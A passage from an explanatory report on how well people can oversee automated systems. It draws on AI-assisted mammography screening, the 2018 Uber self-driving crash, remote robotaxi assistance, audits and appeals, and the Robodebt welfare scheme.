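| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

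The radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not raise this rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met that aim but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", 82 compared with 93, without mentioning this uncertainty.

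The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI support led to 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have spared women worse disease later, but some might never have caused harm, and treating them would not have helped those women. Hernström and colleagues give some grounds for optimism. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, mainly small and without spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds should make the balance of benefit and harm clearer.

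All the radiologists in the Swedish study worked at one centre, most were experienced, and they used one AI product. But detection was also higher with AI in Germany. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 5.7 without, with about the same number of recalls.

### Teamwork or allocation?

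MASAI clearly reduced work by allocating readers according to the AI's score. In the interim results for the first 39,996 women with AI support, about 7% had a score of 10, and this group had 208 of the 244 cancers found. Among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, the radiologists found six cancers. A second reader would find very little in that group, so the hospital could use that reader's time elsewhere.

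The number of readers cannot explain why the radiologists found more cancers, though. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, women with a score of 10 also had two readers and everyone else had fewer, which on its own should have left detection the same or lowered it. The gain must have come from the AI's output, or from how the radiologists read once they had seen it.

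Lång and colleagues intended to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. A radiologist who knows that about one in 14 women with a score of 10 has cancer will look harder and recall those women more readily. If she knows that cancer is very rare among women with low scores, she will raise fewer false alarms. This is the same influence on judgement that produces automation bias, used on purpose with a score that is usually informative. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might rely on it too much over time.

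The radiologists often overruled the AI. Of 490 women it placed in the highest risk category, they recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. They cleared the other 301, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling everyone the AI flagged would have sent hundreds more women for further tests.

MASAI had only two groups, so nobody can tell how much the score, the marks and the recall instruction each contributed. Other studies partly separate these effects. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists in the Korean study AI-STREAM, who each read alone as is normal there, found 13.8% more cancers with AI marks, and recalls did not change significantly. This suggests that teamwork helps even without any division of cases. But much depends on the tool. Lång and colleagues report that an older generation of software that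 marked suspicious spots increased false alarms so much that its use in screening could not be justified.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations with past images, and compared three ways of using AI. When the AI determined how many people read an image, cancer detection stayed about the same, recalls fell by 11%, and initial readings fell by 44% to 70%. When the AI replaced one of the two readers, detection also stayed about the same, but the effect on recalls varied. When the AI only marked images for the radiologists, detection may have risen, but only two studies tested this and the estimate was very uncertain. The evidence that AI can save work by allocating readers is therefore stronger than the evidence that radiologists find more cancers with its help.

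MASAI cannot show synergy in the strict sense either, because it had no group in which the AI read alone. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 examinations, did include a comparison with the AI reading alone. Sossavi and colleagues list these results.

| Who read the images | Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
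| Two radiologists and the AI | 4.84 | 3.10% |
| The AI as the only reader | 4.43 | 1.55% |

Adding one radiologist to the AI raised the number of cancers found by 0.27 per 1,000, or about 15 in the whole study. It also led to 12.5 more recalls per 1,000, which is about 46 for each additional cancer. Whether the pair did better than the AI alone depends on how many recalls a screening programme will accept to find one more cancer.

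## Can a person standing by catch a rare failure in time?

A safety backstop is useful only if she can act before the harm occurs. Whether she can depends on a time budget:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm occurs

The time available to catch a failure starts when its first sign appears. It has to cover the machine's response too, such as the seconds a car takes to brake. If refusals at the welfare office jump at eight in the evening and the letters go out at six in the morning, the supervisor has ten hours to notice the jump, find the cause and hold back the batch. Someone watching over a self-driving car may have three seconds. The time needed to notice is the hardest to estimate, because a person who is looking elsewhere may not notice at all.

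### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

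| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
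| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held off braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the steering wheel |

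The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict her path. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, which it discarded whenever it reclassified the object. After each reclassification, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no earlier movement. Uber's engineers had also not allowed for pedestrians trying to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered such people and trained for them.

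The software did not brake, because Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency that called for hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not signal to her that this second had begun. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

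The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where the NTSB found she had put the phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds at a stretch without incident.

A more attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, while the actual operator left herself about one second. The car was still coming out of a curve 5.6 seconds before impact, and even a careful driver might not have seen Herzberg yet. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact and needed about 2.1 seconds to brake to a stop.

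That estimate may slightly overstate what a backstop can do. An ordinary driver who sees someone in the road brakes at once. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so an operator also had to judge whether the software was about to deal with the problem, which takes up part of the two seconds.

Uber had also removed much of what could have made up for an inattentive operator. The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off while Uber's software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit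 her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second employee who logged unusual events. After installing a tablet that made logging easier, Uber gave that job to the operator, which let the company put more cars on the road. That left nobody beside her who might have seen the danger or told her to put the phone away. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers.

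The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, although in the NTSB's view the company had contributed to the death. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson, writing for Reuters. At a hearing on 28 July 2023, the date given in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.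 Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. They also argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by sending her out alone.

### Why watching a reliable machine is so hard

Psychologists had described the conditions for this kind of failure long before anyone tested a self-driving car on a public road. The operator did break a clear rule, and most people would blame her.

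In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her examples. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. And a company that installs a machine because it is more reliable than the operator then asks the operator to make sure it is working.

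Bainbridge also explained why taking over is slow. People who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such preparation, so she must either act on very little information or take time she may not have to learn more. Automation therefore lengthens the part of the time budget needed to understand the situation.

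The more reliable a system is, the less often the person watching it sees a failure, the worse she becomes at detecting one, and the longer she takes to notice it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while everything works and makes them worse when something fails. This happens partly because people often automate a task so that they can do something else, and their attention shifts to that. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. An operator who looked away on such a route would nearly always have done so without consequence, so looking away could become a habit.

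Attention declines even when a person is trying hard. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, quotes her conclusion from such experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She thought it humanly impossible to monitor for unlikely faults in this way.

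Mackworth's participants still caught most of the double steps, and a city street offers more to look at than a dial, so "impossible" is too strong. Declining attention cannot explain the crash in Tempe, because the operator was looking down from the start of the trip. But an employer who replaced her with someone perfectly conscientious would still have had to deal with declining attention.

Rare events are easy to miss even when a person is looking straight at them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

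Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the usual explanation for why people miss rare targets. People who seldom find a target want stronger evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner when they see nothing. This is often sensible, because most of their searches contain no target. Some misses also seem to be hasty responses, which people correct if they can go back to their last answer, but a person acting as a safety backstop may not have that chance.

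The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists tested by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe missed 30% of cancers when reading mammograms during normal screening, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. In a game that simulates airport security, players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

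These percentages come from people who judged one still image after another, so they do not predict how many failures a supervisor will miss in a control room. But they are a reason not to estimate her catch rate from a training exercise full of failures. If the welfare system goes badly wrong once in 1,000 batches, a supervisor who caught nine out of ten faults in training may do much worse at work.

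### Why Stanislav Petrov succeeded

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites watching American missile bases. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov was supposed to pass a warning up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds.

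A siren got Petrov's full attention at once, so he did not have to notice the warning unaided. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive. His superiors needed part of that time to decide how to respond, which left him several minutes to think. To act, he only had to make a telephone call.

He also had reasons outside the satellite data to doubt the warning. He later said that he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would have left the United States open to retaliation. He knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground-based radar, a separate system, showed no missiles. Without this knowledge, he could only have believed the screen or guessed.

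Petrov's task was also easier than the Uber operator's in one respect, because he had to reject an alarm and waiting for more evidence helped him do so. The operator had to see a danger before any alarm sounded, and every tenth of a second spent waiting would have left less time to react.

Petrov's case is weak evidence that people make good backstops in general. He later put the chance that the alarm was false at about 50%, and the story is famous because he turned out to be right. Nobody knows how many officers would have done the same, or whether his superiors would have caught the mistake if he had passed the alarm on. Designers can copy the conditions he worked under, which were a loud signal, a separate source of evidence and several minutes to compare the two.

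### Cameras, alarms and safe stops

After the crash, Uber installed cameras that detect when an operator has looked away from the road for several seconds, alert the operator immediately and send a report to a supervisor. It also brought back the second employee and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. The NTSB judged that the second employee and the cameras began to address the weaknesses in Uber's supervision.

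These measures would probably have stopped someone from watching television at the wheel. They are less useful against the decline that Mackworth measured, because a camera can record where a person is looking but not whether she is taking anything in. Four hours is also eight times the half hour that Bainbridge thought anyone could watch effectively when little happens. An employer could learn more by planting errors and counting how many the operator catches.

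Bainbridge proposed that an automatic alarm do the monitoring. An alarm helps a person notice a failure sooner, provided it sounds early enough. Uber's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use. Volvo's would have sounded 2.3 seconds earlier, and because it did not depend on Uber's software, it could have sounded while that software was still misreading the scene.

The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a car's software assesses 100,000 situations, of which ten are dangerous. If the alarm detects nine of the ten and goes off wrongly in 1% of the others, it sounds about 1,009 times, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. The operator must again watch for something rare, this time a genuine alarm among false ones, and will be tempted to dismiss the alarms. A less sensitive alarm would sound less often, but it would also sound later or miss more real dangers.

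Designers can avoid relying on a person for the most urgent response by giving the system a safe state that it enters by itself. Automatic emergency braking does this, as does a system in US Air Force fighters that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies report that the fighter system has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots more complacent. After the crash, Uber changed its software to brake hard in an emergency even if braking can only soften the impact. It also cut the top speed in its tests from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph a car takes 1.8 times as long to cover the same distance, which gives everyone more time to react, and it can stop in less space.

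However, which state is safe depends on the circumstances. A stationary car is usually harmless, but it can block a fire engine. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The manoeuvre was meant to reduce risk, but the software did not recognise that she was under the car.

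### Helpers at a distance

Robotaxi companies such as Waymo have moved the person from the driver's seat to a remote support role. When Waymo's software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a question and a view from the car's cameras to a remote assistant, who might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way around an obstacle. The software continues to drive and can reject the suggestion.

She has more time in this arrangement because she works on problems that can wait, usually while the car is stopped or moving slowly. The car has to avoid collisions without her, since no one could receive a question, study the images and answer within two seconds. She also doesn't need to watch for hours, because she can wait for an alert from the software. But like the welfare system that gave the cleaner a clear score, the software sends no alert when it assigns high confidence to a wrong result.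 It would not have alerted her to Herzberg at 5.6 seconds, when it had classified Herzberg as a vehicle in another lane.

Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, the company's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo has an interest in a favorable comparison, and the result does not show how much its remote assistants contributed. It does suggest that a car that handles emergencies by itself can be safer than an ordinary driver, without anyone standing by to take the wheel.

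Remote help is also limited by the number of helpers. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is plenty if cars run into difficulty at different times, but long waits are possible if many need help at once. If 1,000 cars asked a question in the same minute and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer 140 questions a minute, and the last car would wait about seven minutes.

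On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the requests piled up and some cars waited in the road for an answer, adding to the congestion. The company suspended its service in the city, then announced that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. In practice, this means relying less on people when many cars need help at once.

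A helper with enough time can also be wrong. In Austin in January 2026, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

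## What can a person achieve by challenging the system?

A challenger can expose errors that a system's users have learned to accept. She needs a reason to look for errors, the skill to find them and enough power to get them corrected. American bank supervisors set out these requirements in 2011 for challenging the statistical models that banks use to decide whom to lend to and how much money to keep in reserve. A faulty model can cost a bank a lot of money.

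### Effective challenge in banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made "effective challenge" a guiding principle for banks in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes, and said it depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

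Suppose a bank wants to use a model that estimates how likely mortgage applicants are to default. An analyst whose bonus depends on launching it on time has little incentive to find fault with it. An outside director has no bonus at stake, but if she cannot follow the statistics, the developers can easily deflect her questions. A trained and independent validator may discover that the developers built the model on data only from years when house prices were rising. But if she has no influence, the lending department can ignore her finding and use the model anyway.

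According to the agencies, challengers have stronger incentives to criticize when they are separate from the developers and when pay and company culture reward criticism. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and the support of senior managers. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), says validators should generally be staff who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. It allows developers and users to do some of the testing if an independent person reviews it, and calls for banks to review every model at least once a year.

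The agencies also explained why a bank should not leave the job of challenging a model to the people who use it. Users know the business and may notice strange results, but they concentrate on the parts of the model that affect their own pay or performance. They are also less likely to question a result that benefits them. By the same logic, a welfare office under pressure to save money would question surprising approvals more readily than surprising refusals.

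On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge but now describes it as requiring expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The description no longer includes pay and culture, or the yearly review, since banks may now set the frequency of review to suit the model.

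The new text is also weaker. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. It therefore applies to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to a chatbot that advises loan officers. The agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

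Businesses outside banking have borrowed the approach. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture said on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that his team applies lessons from banks' model risk management to media, retail and telecommunications companies. The agencies based their principles on supervisory experience rather than experiments, so the main argument for the principles is that a challenge plainly fails when any of the three conditions is missing.

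### Distrusting the overseer too

Bank supervisors worry mainly about the model, but Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, extends this distrust to the people who check it. Overseers may lack the competence to judge a system or have the wrong incentives. Some are tired, bored or short of time. An outside auditor may go easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again.

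Laux takes his solution from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who saw a paradox in democracy. Elections, courts and the separation of powers are all built on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Because these safeguards limit the damage a bad official can do, citizens can risk trusting the government. Laux argues that oversight of AI should work the same way. If an organisation assumes that both the system and its overseers will sometimes fail, and prepares for both, the public has good reason to trust the result. He derives six principles, which the table applies to the hypothetical welfare office.

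| Principle | What it requires | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Reasons for using the system, and evidence that its overseers can do their job | The office tests whether caseworkers catch errors before it relies on them |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors serve for a limited time | A different firm audits the system every few years |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | A panel of three decides disputed refusals |
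| Limited competence of institutions | No overseer has unchecked power | A second body can review the auditor's work |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can appeal, and overseers answer for their failures | The cleaner can take his refusal to a tribunal |
| Transparency | The public can learn how the oversight works and how well | The office publishes the results of its tests |

These principles can conflict. An auditor who has to leave after three years is harder to capture, but she takes her knowledge of the system with her. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of skill.

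If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time. The gain is much smaller if they share the system's mistakes, which may happen when they all read its score before meeting. Two reviewers who disagree have no majority, and Laux thinks two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by combining their judgements. Laux also warns that groups can become polarised or amplify their members' errors.

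Laux argues by analogy with political institutions and does not test his principles. He expects them to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure they will improve competence. Even where an organisation wants proof that its overseers are effective, it may struggle to define success, because people agree more readily on what counts as an injury than on what counts as an unfair decision. On the podcast he said that an employer can hand an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and tick a box, but has to test her afterwards to find out whether the instructions work.

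### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers find it hard to judge a case independently once they have read the system's answer. An organisation can therefore ask them to record a decision first, then show them the system's output and let them revise their decision.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. In two experiments, participants judged defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. Judging first is supposed to prevent this effect, although the participants were not real judges.

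Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a person's automatic agreement with an AI. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compares three of them with simpler designs that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation. The 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made them choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. However, they helped most the participants who scored high on "need for cognition", the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. An employer who introduces such a design may therefore improve the work of the most reflective overseers but do little for the rest.

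The designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. People also often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes in the context of AI-assisted writing. Overseers who resent a design may try to get around it, for example by entering a careless first answer just to see the system's answer.

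Judging first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. In terms of the override condition, judging first raised both the catch rate and the false override rate.

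An independent first judgement is more useful if someone else settles any disagreement with the system. Suppose the welfare system gets 500 of 10,000 approve-or-refuse decisions wrong, and a caseworker who cannot see its scores gets 800 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in about 40 cases and they disagree in about 1,220. A colleague who settles nine in ten disagreements correctly leaves 122 errors, which makes about 162 in total with the 40 cases that both got wrong.

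The caseworker is wrong in 760 of the 1,220 disagreements, so a disagreement is only a reason to look again. Her mistakes may also overlap with the system's, because some applications are hard for everybody. If they share 250 errors, 330 errors remain after the colleague's review. That is still well below 500, but the office has to pay for the caseworker to read every file.

### Auditing at random

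A random audit takes less work because the auditor reads only a sample. The office picks decisions at random, including approvals and cases that nobody has complained about, and an independent person decides each one again from scratch.

If a fault affects a share p of decisions, each randomly chosen case has a probability of 1 − p of being free of it. All n cases in a sample are free of it with a probability of (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty case is therefore

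1 − (1 − p)^n

| Frequency of the fault | 60 cases | 300 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, the auditor needs about 3/p cases for a 95% chance of encountering the fault. At 20 minutes per file, she would need 100 hours to read 300 files and more than 3,300 hours to read all 10,000. The sample size needed barely depends on how many decisions the system makes, provided the sample is only a small part of them, so an audit of 300 decisions is nearly as informative for a system that makes a million a year as for one that makes 10,000.

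The formula gives the chance that the sample contains a faulty case, but the auditor may fail to recognise it. If she recognises 60% of the faulty cases she reads, her chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of cases in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 84%, and she needs to read about 500 cases to get back to 95%. If she only corrects the cases she finds, the rule that caused them stays in place.

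She can check fewer cases if she suspects where the errors are. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 decisions contain the cleaner's error, and all of them concern the 2,000 applicants with irregular earnings. The error is then five times as common in that group as overall, and a random sample of 59 cases from the group has a 95% chance of including at least one. But an auditor who samples only where she expects errors will miss those that nobody suspects, so part of the sample should still come from all decisions.

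Random audits are unlikely to catch rare, disastrous faults. The office would need to audit about 300,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects one in 100,000. The audits also come after the decisions have taken effect, unless the office holds the decisions back until the audit is done.

### Appeals by the people affected

The person affected by a decision has a strong incentive to challenge it and often has information the system lacks. The cleaner, for example, knows why last month was busy. But he may not know he can appeal, or may be too ill, busy or discouraged to do so.

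Most treatment denials go unchallenged in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment. The health policy organisation KFF (2025), in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*, reported that insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests that year. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

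The success rate of appeals can't be applied to all denials, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. They and their doctors may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, so the denials they leave alone may be correct more often. Successful appeals amount to only 9.6% of all denials (11.7% × 81.7%). The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if every denial without an appeal was right, to about 98%, if every one of them was wrong.

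A patient can win an appeal even if the insurer made no mistake on the information it had, because doctors sometimes send a missing document with the appeal. In those cases the patient needed the treatment all along, but the insurer may have refused it because the paperwork was incomplete.

A random audit avoids the problem of selection. The inspector general of the US health department had experts examine a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued during one week in June 2019 (*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, 2022). The experts found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure is not directly comparable to the success rate of appeals, because it comes from an earlier year and the audit applied a narrower test than an appeal does. But it suggests that the success rate of appeals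 greatly exaggerates how often insurers are wrong, and that many people go without care they are entitled to.

The same mistake can distort arguments about AI. Patients' families have sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that it has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, appeals have shown that roughly 0.2% of denials were wrong, and nearly all the others were never appealed. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to decide coverage.

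Appeals are a good way to correct individual decisions and, if somebody compares them, to learn what kinds of mistake occur, but they are a poor way to measure a system's error rate.

### What happened when tribunals ruled against Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. It relied on a simple calculation rather than AI in the modern sense. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averages were higher, the government could demand money back unless the person proved them wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

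Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the method failed for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. The software would credit her with A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits.

People challenged these debts and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove that a person owed money. He ruled the same way in other cases, and other tribunal members reached similar conclusions. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes how the department complied in the individual cases but continued to use averaging on everybody else. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher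 tier if it thought Carney was wrong, but it did not. The tribunal published only the higher tier's decisions, so the rulings remained largely out of public view.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. Later that month, in a test case brought by Deanna Amato, it conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was invalid. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge noted that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

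The tribunal members were independent and legally competent, and their rulings bound the department in each case before them, but they lacked influence over the method that produced the cases. The Royal Commission recommended that the department tell its most senior official about important tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish lower-tier decisions that matter for law or policy. These measures make a ruling harder to ignore. A stronger rule would require the department to either appeal against such a ruling or suspend the method until it had dealt with the fault.

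### Routine dissent and unjustified doubt

An organisation that assigns someone to object may make better decisions, but it may also gain little. In a group discussion, a devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against the view the others prefer, whatever she believes. Schwenk (1990), in *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making*, pooled earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than simply following an expert's advice.

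Sincere criticism seems to work better than role-played criticism. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups that heard a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers making a decision in groups of three. Groups tend to seek information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement among the members counteracted this tendency more effectively than assigning a devil's advocate did.

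These experiments studied people arguing with one another, so they are indirect evidence about people who challenge software. They most likely apply to the managers who hear the objections. If a reviewer has to submit three objections to every system, her colleagues may learn to treat them as a formality. An office cannot order anyone to have sincere doubts, but it can choose reviewers who are likely to have them, such as an adviser who has spent years helping claimants, and let them decide when they have no objections.

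Challengers can also be too suspicious. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it afterwards, even when they had seen it outperform a person. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake. Challengers are particularly at risk because they spend much of their time looking at the system's mistakes and may rarely see the thousands of cases it gets right.

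An office should judge its challengers by how many of their objections turn out to be correct and how many serious errors they miss, because counting objections would reward a reviewer who disputes everything. Requiring evidence for each objection also helps, since a colleague can check a claim such as "the system ignored his earlier payslips". But the standard of proof has to match what the reviewer can see. If she needs the supplier's code to prove a fault and the supplier will not release it, the requirement prevents her from challenging that fault.

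### When the AI challenges the person

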